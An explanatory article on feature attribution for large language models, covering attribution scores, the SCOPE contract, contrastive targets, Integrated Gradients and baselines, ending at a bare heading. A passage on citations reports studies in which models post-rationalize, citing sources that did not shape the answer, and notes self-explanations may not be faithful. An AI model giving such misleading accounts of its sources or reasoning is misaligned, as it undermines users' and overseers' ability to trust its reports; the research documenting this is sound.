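# Feature attribution for large language models, and how to explain its results to non-expert users

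## What a language model computes and what an attribution score is

Feature attribution is a family of techniques for explaining a single output of a machine-learning model. An attribution method gives each part of the input a number, the attribution score, which represents how much that part contributed to the output. In a model that classifies photographs, the parts are pixels. In a large language model (a neural network that continues a text by predicting what comes next), they are fragments of words, whole words, sentences or longer passages of the input text. *Building Bridges, Not Walls* (Zhang, Han and colleagues, 2025) lists uses for these scores that include finding spurious correlations, where a model relies on a detail with no real bearing on the question, and justifying predictions to users. Those users did not build the model and may not know what the scores measure.

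### From text to probabilities

A program called the tokenizer splits text into tokens, the units a language model works on. Each token comes from a fixed vocabulary, which has about 200,000 entries for OpenAI's GPT-5. In an example from Christoph Molnar's blog post *Old-School Interpretability for LLMs*, the question "Is this the Krusty Krab?" becomes eight tokens: "Is", " this", " the", " Kr", "usty", " Kr", "ab" and "?". A score for "usty" would puzzle most readers. For that reason, Poché, Mullor and colleagues made their open-source library of attribution methods, *Interpreto* (2025), score whole words by default, with tokens or sentences as alternatives.

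The model then looks up an embedding for each token, a long list of numbers that represents the token inside the network. Embeddings matter for attribution because a researcher can nudge a number by a hundredth, while no word lies a hundredth of the way from "good" to "bad". The layers of the network transform these lists and end in one raw number for every token in the vocabulary, the logit. A higher logit means a more likely next token. A standard formula, the softmax, turns the logits $z$ into probabilities that add up to 1:

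$$p(k) = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}, \qquad \log p(k) = z_k - \log \sum_j e^{z_j}$$

The quantity on the right is the log-probability of token $k$. It is never above zero, and the closer it is to zero, the more likely the token. In Molnar's example, the most likely next token is "No", with a log-probability of about −1.018, or a probability of about 36%. Each token has its own logit, but its log-probability also depends on the logits of all the other tokens. A word in the prompt can therefore raise the log-probability of "No" just by lowering the logit of "Yes".

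To write a longer answer, the software picks a token from this distribution, appends it to the text and runs the model again on the longer text. The tokens written so far form the generated prefix. Nguyen (2026), in *The Attribution Contract for Generative Language Models*, writes the probability that a prompt $x$ leads to an answer with the tokens $y_1$ to $y_T$ as a product with one factor per token. Spelled out, it is

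$$P(\text{answer} \mid x) = P(y_1 \mid x) \times P(y_2 \mid x, y_1) \times \cdots \times P(y_T \mid x, y_1, \ldots, y_{T-1})$$

Each factor is the probability of one token, given the prompt and the answer tokens before it. Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum, so the log-probability of a whole answer is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens. After the model outputs a token, it uses that token as input in every later step.

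### One score for each part of the input

Attribution is a narrower thing than explanation, which also covers rules, similar cases and statements of the form "had you written this, the answer would have been that". Sarpong and Commey (2026), in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, define it as the splitting of a single prediction into one contribution per feature. Their definition assumes a model that returns one number. A language model returns a number for every token in its vocabulary, at every step, so somebody has to choose what to explain, and it helps to write that choice into the definition:

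$$\phi(f, x, s) = (\phi_1, \ldots, \phi_d)$$

Here $f$ is the model, $x$ is an input with $d$ parts, and $s$ is the target, the quantity being explained, such as the log-probability of "No". Each part gets one score. A positive score means that the part pushed the target up compared with a baseline, and a negative score means that it pushed the target down compared with that baseline. The baseline could be the same text with the word deleted, or an input whose embeddings are all zero. Different baselines can give different scores for the same word. Sarpong and Commey trace much of the disagreement between methods to choices like this and conclude that "there is no assumption-free feature-attribution method".

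Most tools display the scores as a heatmap, with a colour behind each word that is stronger for a larger score. Poché and colleagues show one for a small classifier that sorts sentences into six emotions. Given "We are thrilled to present you Interpreto!", the classifier predicts joy, and the highlighting marks "thrilled" as the main reason. Generated text needs more than one heatmap, because every output token is a separate prediction. A six-token answer to Molnar's eight-token question produces 48 scores, not counting any for the generated prefix. The *Interpreto* library lets the user select one output word and then colours the words before it. In its demonstration, which pairs a hand-written opening with a hand-written continuation, selecting "models" in the phrase "HF language models" highlights "language" most strongly, a word that appears only in the continuation.

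A two-word example, invented for illustration, gives an idea of how hard it can be to settle on one number per word. Suppose that a model gives texts a score for positive sentiment, and that someone runs it on "not good" and on every shorter version of that text:

| Words present | Positive-sentiment score |
|---|---|
| neither word | 0 |
| "not" alone | −0.5 |
| "good" alone | +2 |
| "not good" | −2 |

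The full text, "not good", scores 2 points below the empty text, and the question is how much of that drop to attribute to each word. Adding "good" to the empty text raises the score by 2 points, but adding it after "not" lowers the score. An attribution method gives "good" a single number despite these opposite effects, and methods differ in how they calculate it.

### Training data, components, citations and self-explanations

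The word "attribution" also covers work that scores something other than the input, so a table of "attribution scores" may not describe input features. Data attribution scores the examples from which the model learned. In its simplest form, a researcher removes one training example, trains the model again and compares the two models' outputs. Repeating this for every example takes far too much computation for a large model, so researchers estimate the effect instead. Component attribution scores parts of the network, such as neurons or layers. If a chatbot gives a wrong drug dose, feature attribution might give a high score to a phrase in the patient's question, data attribution to a web page in the training set, and component attribution to a layer halfway through the network. Zhang and colleagues show that the three kinds of attribution largely share the same mathematics. For example, Shapley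 values, a way of dividing credit that comes from game theory, can be used to score input features, training examples or neurons.

Citations are easier to confuse with attribution, because chatbot users see them every day. In retrieval-augmented generation, a system searches a collection of documents and puts the retrieved passages into the prompt, and many such systems have the model cite a source for each sentence of its answer. *Unifying Corroborative and Contributive Attributions in Large Language Models* (2023) distinguishes corroborative attribution, which finds sources that support a statement, from contributive attribution, which finds sources that helped to cause it. Whether a source corroborates a sentence doesn't depend on which model wrote it. The paper applies the contributive label to training data, and *ContextCite* (2024) extends the distinction to passages in the prompt.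 It gives the example of a model that misreads a fact in its prompt and writes something false. A corroborative search may find nothing, because no passage supports the false sentence, while a contributive method would identify the misread passage, which is the one a person checking the answer needs. Feature attribution is contributive in this sense.

A citation can also be correct even though the model did not use the cited document to produce its answer. Asked "What is the capital of Germany?", a model may answer "Berlin" from what it learned in training and then cite a retrieved document that happens to agree. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) gives this example and calls the behavior post-rationalization. The resulting text is identical to what the model would have written if it had used the document.

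In *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, Khan and Bhuyan (2026) tested an open seven-billion-parameter model for this behaviour. The model answered questions from five numbered passages and cited one passage per sentence. They then copied four consecutive words of an answer into a passage the model had not cited for it, and ran the model again. In one case, the model had named Heath Ledger as the Joker in *The Dark Knight* and cited the article on Ledger. When they added the four words to the plot summary of a Batman television episode, the model gave the same answer but cited the episode instead, although the article on Ledger was still in the prompt.

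Citations followed the planted words for 14.0% and 14.8% of claims on two sets of questions based on Wikipedia, 9.1% on a third, and 2.9% on a set based on other web pages. These rates measure the share of citations that moved under a deliberate manipulation. Khan and Bhuyan interpret them as the share of unfaithful citations, but that share could be higher or lower in ordinary use. Wallat and colleagues had reported up to 57%, but they tested a much larger model and counted only answers in which the planted words reappeared, so the two results are not directly comparable. Both show that a citation marker can follow matching words instead of the evidence behind an answer.

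Users can also ask the model why it answered as it did. According to *What Would Falsify It?* (2026), the reply comes from a separate computation, in which the network runs again on text that now includes the answer. This second computation is not guaranteed to draw on whatever produced the answer. If the reply omits a factor that experimenters know changed the answer, the omission does not show that the second computation ignored that factor, since it may have used the factor without naming it.

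Self-explanations seem to carry some information about the model that other models' explanations lack. *A Positive Case for Faithfulness* (2026) replaced models' explanations of their own answers with other models' explanations of the same answers. In all five model families, the original explanations were more useful for predicting the explained model's behaviour. *An Empirical Study of Counterfactual Self-Explanations in LLMs* (2026) reports that when models edited a text to change their own decision about it, larger models succeeded more often. The study still warns against treating such edits as direct access to a model's reasoning, and *From Plausible to Actionable* (2026) adds that the same model can explain the same input differently from one run to the next. A self-explanation is generated text, whereas an attribution score is the result of a defined calculation on the model. Neither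 is faithful by default, meaning that it may not reflect what drove the output, even if it looks plausible to a reader.

### Who can compute the scores

Some attribution methods require access to the model's internals. *Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (2024) defines white-box access as full access to a system, including its weights (the learned numbers that determine its behaviour), its activations (the intermediate values it computes for a given input) and its gradients (how fast an output changes with small changes to the input or the weights). A model's developer has this access. According to *AI Forensics Across White-, Grey-, and Black-Box Access* (2026), a company that builds a product on another firm's model usually has only its own prompts and logs, and an outside regulator may have only inputs and outputs.

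Anyone with suitable hardware can download an open-weights model and compute gradients on it. But *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) notes that white-box access typically does not include the training data. A person who has only the weights can score the words of a prompt but not the examples from which the model learned.

Perturbation methods remove or alter parts of the input and record how the output changes. They do not need the model's internals, but they need the target's value for each altered input, usually a log-probability, which commercial services do not always supply. Anthropic's *OpenAI SDK compatibility* states that its OpenAI-compatible interface to the Claude models ignores requests for log-probabilities and returns that field empty. OpenAI's *Create chat completion* offers log-probabilities for output tokens but warns that support for its settings can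 differ between models, particularly newer reasoning models. In a user forum thread, *GPT 5.2 LogProbs support removed?*, one poster quotes an error message stating that log-probabilities are not available for reasoning models. Even when a service returns log-probabilities, they are for the answer the model has just written. If an altered prompt leads to a different answer, they do not in general show how probable the original answer would have been.

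As a fallback for closed models, Molnar suggests recording only whether the most likely token changes. The resulting scores are much rougher, since most changes to the input shift the probabilities without changing which token is most likely. The number of calls to the model is the other obstacle, as he estimates that Shapley values take at least a couple of hundred. So researchers commonly run perturbation methods on open models too. Poché and colleagues' library offers four perturbation methods and six gradient-based ones, all for models in the format of Hugging Face, the main public repository of open models. They estimate that an attribution typically requires 10 to 100 runs of the model, or 5 to 20 gradient computations, which takes seconds. However, the scores describe the model that produced them, so an attribution from an open model is not evidence of why a closed chatbot gave a similar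 answer.

### The people who ask

Most people who receive an answer from a language model have no such access and would not know how to use it. They depend on someone else to compute the scores and make them usable, and what they want to know varies. A patient whose hospital chatbot has advised an urgent appointment may want to know which symptom prompted the advice, and whether the medicine they mentioned at the end of their message made any difference. Attribution scores are relevant to both questions if they are assigned to the patient's words.

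A loan applicant wants to know what counted against the application and what to change before trying again. Attribution scores help only with the first question. A negative score for "self-employed" means that the phrase moved the model's output towards refusal compared with some baseline, not that a salaried job would have secured the loan. Sarpong and Commey say that confusing attributions with causal effects is a major source of misreading where the stakes are high.

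An office worker who finds a figure in a summary that they don't remember from the report has a narrower concern. They want to see the passage it came from, or to learn that there is none. Nguyen discusses a similar case, in which an invented detail may trace back to a span of the source document or to words the model had just written. The source text needs attention in the first case, and the way the model generates text in the second.

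## Which question an attribution to generated text answers

A classifier that sorts loan applications into "approve" and "refuse" has one output per application, so it is clear what an attribution explains. When a language model generates text, each token it outputs becomes input for later tokens, so an attribution could answer several different questions. If an office worker asks where a figure in a summary came from, the question could concern the last token of the figure, the sentence around it or the whole summary. The words the model wrote just before the figure could count as a cause of it or as part of what needs explaining. These choices can change the attribution scores.

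### The five choices in an Attribution Contract

Nguyen argues that attribution scores for generated text have no fixed meaning until the analyst states five choices, and calls a statement of all five an Attribution Contract. The initials of the choices spell SCOPE:

- The score is the number that the method divides among the input parts, such as a token's logit, log-probability or probability.
- The conditioning is whatever the analyst holds fixed. Fixed words stay in the model's input and still affect the prediction, but the method does not vary them and they get no credit.
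- The output is the piece of text to explain, which can be one token, a sentence or a whole answer.
- The process is the way the model generates text. Most language models write from left to right. A diffusion language model refines a whole sequence over many rounds, in no fixed order, so it has no "next token" to explain. A user might instead ask which round settled on the answer "Paris".
- The eligible features are the parts that may receive credit, for instance the prompt alone, or the prompt together with the generated prefix.

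The score and the output together define the target, $s$ in the formula $\phi(f, x, s)$. The contract's five choices do not include a baseline or a method, so two analysts who agree on all five can still get different attribution scores.

### One translation, three questions

Nguyen's main example is a model that receives the prompt 'Translate to French: "The dog is black."' and writes "Le chien est noir". The model, the prompt, the answer and the attribution method stay the same throughout. Only the contract changes:

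| Setting | Text to explain | Held fixed | Can receive credit |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local next-token | "noir" | nothing | the prompt and "Le chien est" |
| Prompt-conditioned | "noir" | "Le chien est" | the prompt |
| Span-level | "Le chien est noir" | the French sentence | the prompt |

In the local next-token setting, "Le chien est" gets most of the credit because those words narrow down what can come next. In the prompt-conditioned setting, "black" gets the most credit. The French words still help the model predict "noir", but the scores divide up only what the prompt contributes once those words are in place. The span-level setting adds up the log-probabilities of all the tokens in the French sentence, so the score for "dog" also reflects its effect on "chien".

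A person who wants to know why the translation contains "noir" would probably find only the prompt-conditioned map helpful. The local map is also correct, but it answers a question about how French sentences continue.

### The self-attribution fallacy

Suppose a summary contains a detail that appears nowhere in the source document, and someone runs an attribution method on the invented word, with the document and the unfinished summary as input. The heatmap shows strong colours on the last few words of the summary and faint ones on the document. It would be a mistake to conclude from this that the document had nothing to do with the error and that the model made up the detail from its own earlier words. Nguyen calls this mistake the self-attribution fallacy, which means using credit on the model's own words to answer a question about the prompt.

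This heatmap comes from a local next-token setting, so it shows which words helped predict the next one. To find which part of the document contributed to the invented detail, the analyst has to hold the summary fixed up to that point and assign credit only to the document.

Even if a prompt-conditioned map shows only low scores for the document, the document may still have caused the invented detail. A misleading passage may have shaped an earlier sentence of the summary, which then led to that detail. Because the analyst holds the earlier sentence fixed, the scores do not include the passage's effect through it.

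### How much the choices change the scores

Nguyen measured how much attribution the generated prefix receives in OLMoE-1B-7B, a small open model. The model answered 120 questions from Natural Questions, a public question-answering dataset, in at most 16 tokens each. Nguyen used Integrated Gradients, which adds up gradients at many points between a baseline and the real input. When both the prompt and the prefix could receive attribution, the prefix received 29% of the attribution mass (the total of all scores, ignoring their signs). The question received 25%, and the system prompt (standing instructions that come before the question) received 10%.

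The remaining 36% fell on chat-template tokens, the markers that separate the parts of a conversation. Much of it went to the marker that opens the text, which tends to get high scores even though it carries no content. If a heatmap hides these markers, the model's own words account for about 45% of what is left.

Fixing the prefix also changed the ranking of the prompt tokens. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings was 0.63, where 1 means identical orders and about 0 means unrelated ones. On average, the two rankings shared only 56% of their top five prompt tokens.

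Changing the score had a similar effect, even though the explained token stayed the same. Rankings based on the logit and the log-probability had a correlation of 0.57, and those based on the logit and the probability had a correlation of 0.62. The lowest correlation, 0.47, was between log-probability and probability. This is surprising at first, since a higher log-probability always means a higher probability. The reason lies in the gradients:

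$$\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$$

At every point on the path from the baseline to the input, the gradient of the probability equals the gradient of the log-probability multiplied by the probability at that point. Attributing the probability therefore gives more weight to points where the token is likely, and can rank the words differently from attributing the log-probability. Removing one word at a time avoids this problem, because the removal that lowers the probability most also lowers the log-probability most.

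The measurements cover one attribution method and short answers from one model. A long answer has many more prefix tokens, so its split could be quite different. The model also routes each token through a selection of subnetworks, and Integrated Gradients is numerically unreliable on models of this type, so some of the reordering may be noise. The percentages are best read as one example of how large the effect can be.

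Users of attribution software make these choices whether or not they notice them. *LLM Attribution Classes*, the documentation for the attribution library Captum, lists log-probability as the default score for the library's perturbation methods and probability as an alternative. Users can also supply their own target text, so the scores may explain text that the model never wrote. It can be hard to tell whether a tool gives credit to the prefix. Nguyen groups Captum with tools that typically do, but the documentation describes the scores as attributions for the input prompt.

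### Why this word and not that one

Even if only the prompt can receive credit, an attribution for a single word can answer several questions at once. When a model is asked to translate "black" into French and produces "noir", the instruction accounts for the language and "black" accounts for the colour, but one set of scores mixes the two. A contrastive target separates them by explaining why the model produced one token rather than a particular alternative, called the foil. One would expect the scores to point to "black" in the prompt when the foil is "blanc" (white), and to "French" when the foil is the English word "black".

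Jacovi, Swayamdipta and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations for Model Interpretability*, used contrasts of this kind for text classifiers. Yin and Neubig (2022), in *Interpreting Language Models with Contrastive Explanations*, extended them to language models, where the target becomes a difference between two tokens:

$$s = z_{\text{noir}} - z_{\text{blanc}} = \log p(\text{noir}) - \log p(\text{blanc})$$

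The difference between two tokens' logits equals the difference between their log-probabilities, because the term that converts logits to log-probabilities is the same for both tokens and cancels out. It therefore doesn't matter whether a contrastive target uses logits or log-probabilities, but it does require choosing a foil.

In Yin and Neubig's example, the language model GPT-2 continues "Can you stop the dog from" with "barking". An ordinary gradient method usually gives the most credit to the word just before the prediction, here "from", which explains little more than the "-ing" ending. When Yin and Neubig asked why the model predicted "barking" instead of "crying", the most credit went to "dog", and when they replaced "crying" with "walking", it went to "stop".

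They also tested the approach on pairs of sentences that differ in one word, such as "Katherine can't help herself" and "Katherine can't help himself". Grammar determines which earlier word should decide between the two, here "Katherine". Contrastive scores generally picked out that word better than ordinary scores, which did not always do better than random scores. The advantage of contrastive scores tended to be larger when the deciding word was further from the prediction.

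In a test of simulatability, ten graduate students in machine learning tried to guess which of two words GPT-2 had given a higher probability. They were right 61.4% of the time without an explanation. Ordinary scores raised this to 64.0% with a gradient method and 63.1% with a method that erases words, while contrastive scores raised it to 65.6% and 64.6%, respectively. These gains are small, and the participants already knew how such models work.

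A foil is easy to choose when there are few alternatives, as when the loan applicant asks why the system refused rather than approved the loan. It is harder to choose for open-ended answers. In *Contrastive Attribution in the Wild*, Tan, Zhang and colleagues (2026) collected 926 failures of small open models on four benchmarks. For each failure, they looked for the first wrong token and an alternative that would have put the model back on a correct path. They also required a clear preference for the wrong token. Only about a fifth of the failures met these conditions, ranging from 17% to 41% across the benchmarks.

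Contrastive heatmaps were often informative for the cases that remained. One prompt forbade commas, and the smallest model wrote a comma where " and" would have followed the rule. The word "commas" in the prompt should have counted against the comma, as it clearly did in a larger model, but in the smallest model it did not. The researchers who inspected the heatmaps judged that a heatmap was enough to reveal a pattern like this in most cases on three of the benchmarks. Many mathematical errors remained unexplained. Tan and colleagues suggest contrasting whole phrases or reasoning steps, since some failures build up over several steps rather than beginning at a single token.

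### Influence that passes through earlier text

Many models write out intermediate steps before they answer. The answer may then depend mostly on those steps, which in turn depend on the prompt. An attribution map that measures only the prompt's direct influence on the answer will miss its indirect influence through the steps. *Explaining the Reasoning of Large Language Models Using Attribution Graphs* (Walker and Ewetz, 2025) presents CAGE, a method for tracing this indirect influence.

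Take an invented prompt with three sentences: "A carton holds 12 eggs. Maria buys 3 cartons. She breaks 6 eggs." The model writes "Maria has 36 eggs" and then "30 eggs are left". Suppose that an attribution method finds these direct influences:

| | "A carton holds 12 eggs" | "Maria buys 3 cartons" | "She breaks 6 eggs" | "Maria has 36 eggs" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| "Maria has 36 eggs" | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | – |
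| "30 eggs are left" | 0 | 0 | 0.4 | 0.6 |

Counting only direct influence from the prompt, the final answer appears to depend on the broken eggs and nothing else. CAGE passes the 0.6 for "Maria has 36 eggs" back to the sentences behind it. The carton size and the number of cartons each get 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3, and the broken eggs keep their 0.4. In general, if $A_{t,j}$ is the direct influence of part $j$ on generated part $t$, the total influence $Y_{t,j}$ is

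$$Y_{t,j} = A_{t,j} + \sum_{i} A_{t,i} \, Y_{i,j}$$

where the sum runs over the parts that the model generated before $t$. The direct influences can come from any attribution method. CAGE sets the negative ones to zero and rescales the rest so that the influences on each generated part add up to 1.

Walker and Ewetz tested CAGE on multi-step maths questions to which they had added irrelevant sentences. They counted a relevant sentence as covered if its share of the credit was within 50% of an equal share. CAGE covered more of the relevant sentences than direct-only scores did in 17 of 20 comparisons. The largest gains came with methods that remove or replace sentences, where coverage on one model rose from 0.19 to 0.44. The coverage measure favours an even spread of credit, but sentences in a real problem may not matter equally. CAGE also did better in all of their tests that deleted the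 highest-scoring sentences first and tracked how quickly the answer became less probable.

Because the rescaling makes every generated part pass on all its credit, the scores for the prompt always add up to 1. If the model took a figure from what it had learned in training, CAGE would still distribute the full credit over the prompt, and the office worker couldn't tell from the total that the source document lacks the figure. CAGE also drops negative scores, which removes evidence against the answer. Walker and Ewetz found that keeping these scores made the totals unstable, with signs that flipped from step to step. They describe the graph as an abstraction, not a direct picture of the model's internal computation.

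*Tracing the Evidence* (2026) uses a similar table of influences between tokens for models that read images as well as text. *DeltaTrace* (Liang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) uses a different method, which can explain the reasoning and the answer together. It adds up the log-probabilities of every token in the response, replaces the selected prompt tokens with an end-of-text marker, and divides the resulting change in the total among those tokens. The method keeps negative scores, and the scores add up to the measured change. But a long chain of reasoning contributes many more terms to the total than a one-word answer does, so a prompt word that shaped the wording of the reasoning can get a higher score than the word that decided the answer.

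All these scores treat the response as fixed, but with a different prompt the model might have reasoned differently and still reached the same answer. *Thought Anchors* (2025) addresses this by generating new text. It tests a sentence in the model's reasoning by comparing the final answers, over 100 continuations, when the model writes that sentence and when it writes one with a different meaning. Sentences that plan the next steps or backtrack typically had the largest effect. This result is about what the model would go on to write, whereas a score for a fixed response is about how probable the existing text is.

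### Tokens, words, sentences or documents

The analyst must also choose the size of the parts that receive scores. Whole words are easier to read than fragments such as "usty", but a long document contains thousands of them. For systems that process large collections of text, *TracLLM* (2025) looks for the passages in a long context that led to an output. One practical reason for this approach is that existing methods such as Shapley values can take a lot of computation on long inputs.

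Larger parts can get their scores in two ways. A perturbation method can remove a whole sentence at once and record the change, which is how Walker and Ewetz ran theirs. Other methods score the tokens and then combine the results, and the rule for combining them can decide which sentence comes out on top. Here are three invented sentences with invented token scores:

| Sentence | Token scores | Sum | Average | Sum of positive scores |
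|---|---|---|---|---|
| A, 10 tokens | one +2.0, one −1.8, the rest 0 | 0.2 | 0.02 | **2.0** |
| B, 4 tokens | +0.2 each | 0.8 | **0.2** | 0.8 |
| C, 20 tokens | +0.06 each | **1.2** | 0.06 | 1.2 |

Sentence C has the largest sum, mainly because it is long. Averaging removes that advantage and puts B first. Sentence A contains the strongest evidence on both sides, but its scores nearly cancel, so a heatmap of sums would show it as almost irrelevant. Counting only positive scores puts A first but hides the evidence against the output. A loan applicant whose file has a sentence like A would want to see both the word that counted strongly for the output and the one that counted strongly against it.

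Researchers use all three rules. Walker and Ewetz average token scores to score a sentence. Liang and colleagues sum signed scores to explain a name, a sentence or a passage, which preserves the total. In one test, however, they use only positive scores to rank sentences as evidence.

Sums of token attributions can also mislead if the attributions do not satisfy completeness. In the invented sentiment example, "not good" scores −2, "not" alone scores −0.5 and "good" alone scores +2. Removing "good" from the phrase raises the score from −2 to −0.5, so leave-one-out gives "good" an attribution of −1.5. Removing "not" raises the score from −2 to +2, so "not" gets −4. These attributions add up to −5.5, although the whole phrase contributes only −2 compared with an empty text, because the sum counts the interaction between the two words twice. Removing the phrase as a unit gives the correct total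 but doesn't show that "good" alone would raise the score.

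## Methods based on gradients

Gradient-based methods calculate how fast the target changes as each number in a token's embedding changes, and turn these rates into attribution scores.

If the $i$-th input token has the embedding $e_i = (e_{i1}, \ldots, e_{id})$, the gradient of the target $s$ with respect to that embedding is a list of the same length:

$$\nabla_{e_i} s = \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{i1}}, \ldots, \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{id}}\right)$$

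Each entry in the gradient is a rate of change. If the first entry is 3, adding 0.01 to the first embedding number raises the target by about 0.03, if the other numbers stay the same. To compute the gradient, a forward pass runs the model as usual, from the embeddings to the target. A backward pass then applies the chain rule of calculus layer by layer, from the target back to the embeddings. One forward and one backward pass give the gradients for every token in the input.

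### From a list of rates to one score

An embedding can have thousands of numbers, while a heatmap needs one score per token. One option is the norm, or length, of the gradient:

$$\|\nabla_{e_i} s\| = \sqrt{\sum_k \left(\frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{ik}}\right)^2}$$

The norm of the gradient is the maximum rate at which a tiny change to the embedding, in any direction, can change the target. Bau Lab's *Week 7*, a set of course notes on attribution, uses the term "saliency" for scores based on the size of the gradient. These scores are never negative, so they can't show a loan applicant whether a word counted for or against the application.

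The other common option keeps the sign. Gradient times input multiplies each embedding number by its rate of change and adds up the products, which is the dot product of the two lists:

$$\phi_i = \sum_k e_{ik} \frac{\partial s}{\partial e_{ik}}$$

The idea comes from linear models, where a feature's contribution is its value multiplied by its weight. Sundararajan, Taly and Yan (2017), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks*, describe the gradient as the natural counterpart of those weights in a neural network. In a linear model, the gradient equals the weights. A language model is not linear, so the product of the gradient and a token's embedding only approximates how much the target would fall if the embedding shrank to zero, assuming that the gradient stayed constant as it shrank.

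The two options can give the same token very different scores. Suppose a token's embedding has just two numbers, (0.5, −1), and the gradient is (2, 1). The gradient's norm is about 2.2, but gradient times input is 0.5 × 2 − 1 × 1 = 0. The target is sensitive to this token, but shrinking its embedding slightly would leave the target unchanged because the effects of the two numbers cancel out.

### Saturation

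A gradient describes the target only in the immediate neighbourhood of the input. This causes trouble when the target has levelled off. Sundararajan and colleagues illustrate it with a function equivalent to

$$f(x) = \min(1, x)$$

The function rises with $x$ until $x = 1$ and is flat after that. Suppose the baseline is $x = 0$ and the actual input is $x = 2$. Moving from the baseline to the input raises the output from 0 to 1, and since $x$ is the only input, the whole increase should be attributed to it. But the function is flat at $x = 2$, so the gradient there is 0, and gradient times input gives an attribution of 0 × 2 = 0.

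This problem, known as saturation, breaks a requirement that Sundararajan and colleagues call Sensitivity: if the input and the baseline differ in one feature and produce different outputs, that feature must get a nonzero score.

A language model's probabilities level off in a similar way as they approach 100%. If a token has a probability of 50%, raising its logit by 0.1 adds about 2.5 percentage points. At 99%, the same increase adds only about 0.1 points. Gradients of the probability therefore shrink as a token becomes more likely, even though the words that made it likely matter just as much. Using gradients of the logit instead avoids this flattening, but not any flattening in earlier layers.

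### Integrated Gradients

Integrated Gradients, the method that Sundararajan and colleagues propose, deals with saturation by measuring the gradient at many points between the baseline and the input. For $f(x) = \min(1, x)$, it works as follows:

1. Choose a baseline $x'$, here 0.
2. Draw a straight path from the baseline to the input $x = 2$. A number $\alpha$ between 0 and 1 marks the position on the path, so the point at $\alpha$ is $2\alpha$.
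3. Average the gradient over the path. It is 1 on the first half and 0 on the second half, so the average is 0.5.
4. Multiply the average by the distance from the baseline to the input: 0.5 × 2 = 1.

The score is 1, which is exactly how much the output rose. For an input with many features, the formula for feature $i$ is

$$\text{IG}_i = (x_i - x'_i) \int_0^1 r_i(\alpha) \, d\alpha$$

Here $r_i(\alpha)$ is the gradient of $f$ with respect to feature $i$, measured at the point $x' + \alpha(x - x')$ on the path. The integral is the average gradient from step 3. Software approximates it with the gradients at $m$ evenly spaced points:

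$$\text{IG}_i \approx (x_i - x'_i) \times \frac{1}{m} \sum_{k=1}^{m} \frac{\partial f(x' + \frac{k}{m}(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

With five steps, the example gives gradients of 1, 1, 0, 0 and 0, and a score of 0.8 instead of 1. With 25 steps, the score is 0.96.

For text, the features are the individual numbers in the token embeddings, and all the embeddings move along the path together. A token's score is the sum of the scores for the numbers in its embedding.

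The scores satisfy completeness, which means that they add up to the difference between the output for the input and the output for the baseline. This follows from the chain rule. As $\alpha$ increases, the output changes at the rate

$$\frac{d}{d\alpha} f(x' + \alpha(x - x')) = \sum_i (x_i - x'_i) \frac{\partial f(x' + \alpha(x - x'))}{\partial x_i}$$

Integrating both sides from 0 to 1 gives the total change in the output, $f(x) - f(x')$, on the left and the sum of the scores on the right.

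Completeness also gives the size and sign of the scores a meaning, as *Four Axiomatic Characterizations of the Integrated Gradients Attribution Method* (2023) notes. If the scores add up to a rise of 4 in the log-probability, a word with a score of 1 accounts for a quarter of that rise, whereas a gradient norm of 1 can't be read as a share of it.

The scores from integrated gradients should add up to the difference between the model's output for the input and its output for the baseline, so developers can use the sum to check the approximation. Sundararajan and colleagues found that 20 to 300 steps usually brought the sum within 5% of the true difference, and they advise adding steps if the gap is larger. For a translation system, they needed 100 to 1,000 steps. In that system, "morning" received most of the credit for the German word "morgen". They also applied the method to a model that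 classified questions by the type of answer required, and found that it treated the name "charles" as a sign of a yes/no question, a spurious correlation of the kind attribution is meant to expose.

### "Not good" under both methods

The two-word sentiment example shows how much the choice of method can matter. This formula reproduces its four scores:

$$f(a, b) = -0.5a + 2b - 3.5ab$$

Here $a$ is 1 if "not" is present and 0 if it is absent, and $b$ does the same for "good". The last term is the interaction between the words, which only counts when both are present. The rates of change are

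$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial a} = -0.5 - 3.5b, \qquad \frac{\partial f}{\partial b} = 2 - 3.5a$$

For the full phrase, $a = b = 1$, so gradient times input gives −4 for "not" and −1.5 for "good". These match the leave-one-out scores because the formula is linear in each variable when the other is held fixed. They therefore also add up to −5.5 instead of −2.

Integrated Gradients starts from the empty text and increases both words together, so $a = b = \alpha$. The average of $\alpha$ along the path is one half, which gives

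$$\text{IG}_{\text{not}} = -0.5 - \frac{3.5}{2} = -2.25, \qquad \text{IG}_{\text{good}} = 2 - \frac{3.5}{2} = +0.25$$

The scores now add up to −2, as completeness requires, and the score for "good" has changed sign. Increasing "good" raises the output along the first 57% of the path, then lowers it once "not" is strong enough. The positive part is slightly larger over the whole path, so the score for "good" is positive.

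Both scores for "good" are correct. The −1.5 describes the phrase as it stands, where "good" makes the text more negative because "not" precedes it. The +0.25 is the word's share of the total change from an empty text to "not good", when each word takes half of the interaction. Users need the first score to decide whether to delete "good", and the second to divide the whole result between the words. If a heatmap colours "good" strongly red or faintly green without explanation, they can't tell which score it shows.

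### Choosing a baseline for text

A black image is a fairly natural baseline for image models. Sundararajan and colleagues want a baseline to carry no signal and produce an output near zero, so that the scores describe the input alone. For text, they recommend all-zero embeddings. They acknowledge that this isn't a valid text input, but argue that it works because training tends to leave unimportant words with small embeddings. Bau Lab lists alternatives, including padding tokens, the average embedding and random text, and warns that the choice can change the scores dramatically.

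It is also hard to get an output near zero from a language model, which produces a full set of probabilities for any input, even a row of zeros. If the model spread these probabilities evenly over a vocabulary of 200,000 tokens, each token would have a log-probability of about −12.2. For a token whose actual log-probability is −1, the scores would then have to add up to 11.2. Part of that total reflects only the difference between readable text and no text. A contrastive target, such as "noir" rather than "blanc", comes closer to the recommended zero output, because its value is zero whenever the baseline makes both words equally likely.

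The baseline also controls which words can receive credit. In the sentiment example, changing the baseline from empty text to "good" changes the scores to −4 for "not" and 0 for "good". A word that is the same in the baseline and the input always gets 0, because the formula multiplies by the difference between them. Nguyen used this to hold the generated prefix fixed, with a baseline that had zeros for the prompt tokens but the real embeddings for the prefix. Sundararajan and colleagues similarly kept the start and end markers in the baseline for their translation system.

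### Paths through points that are not words

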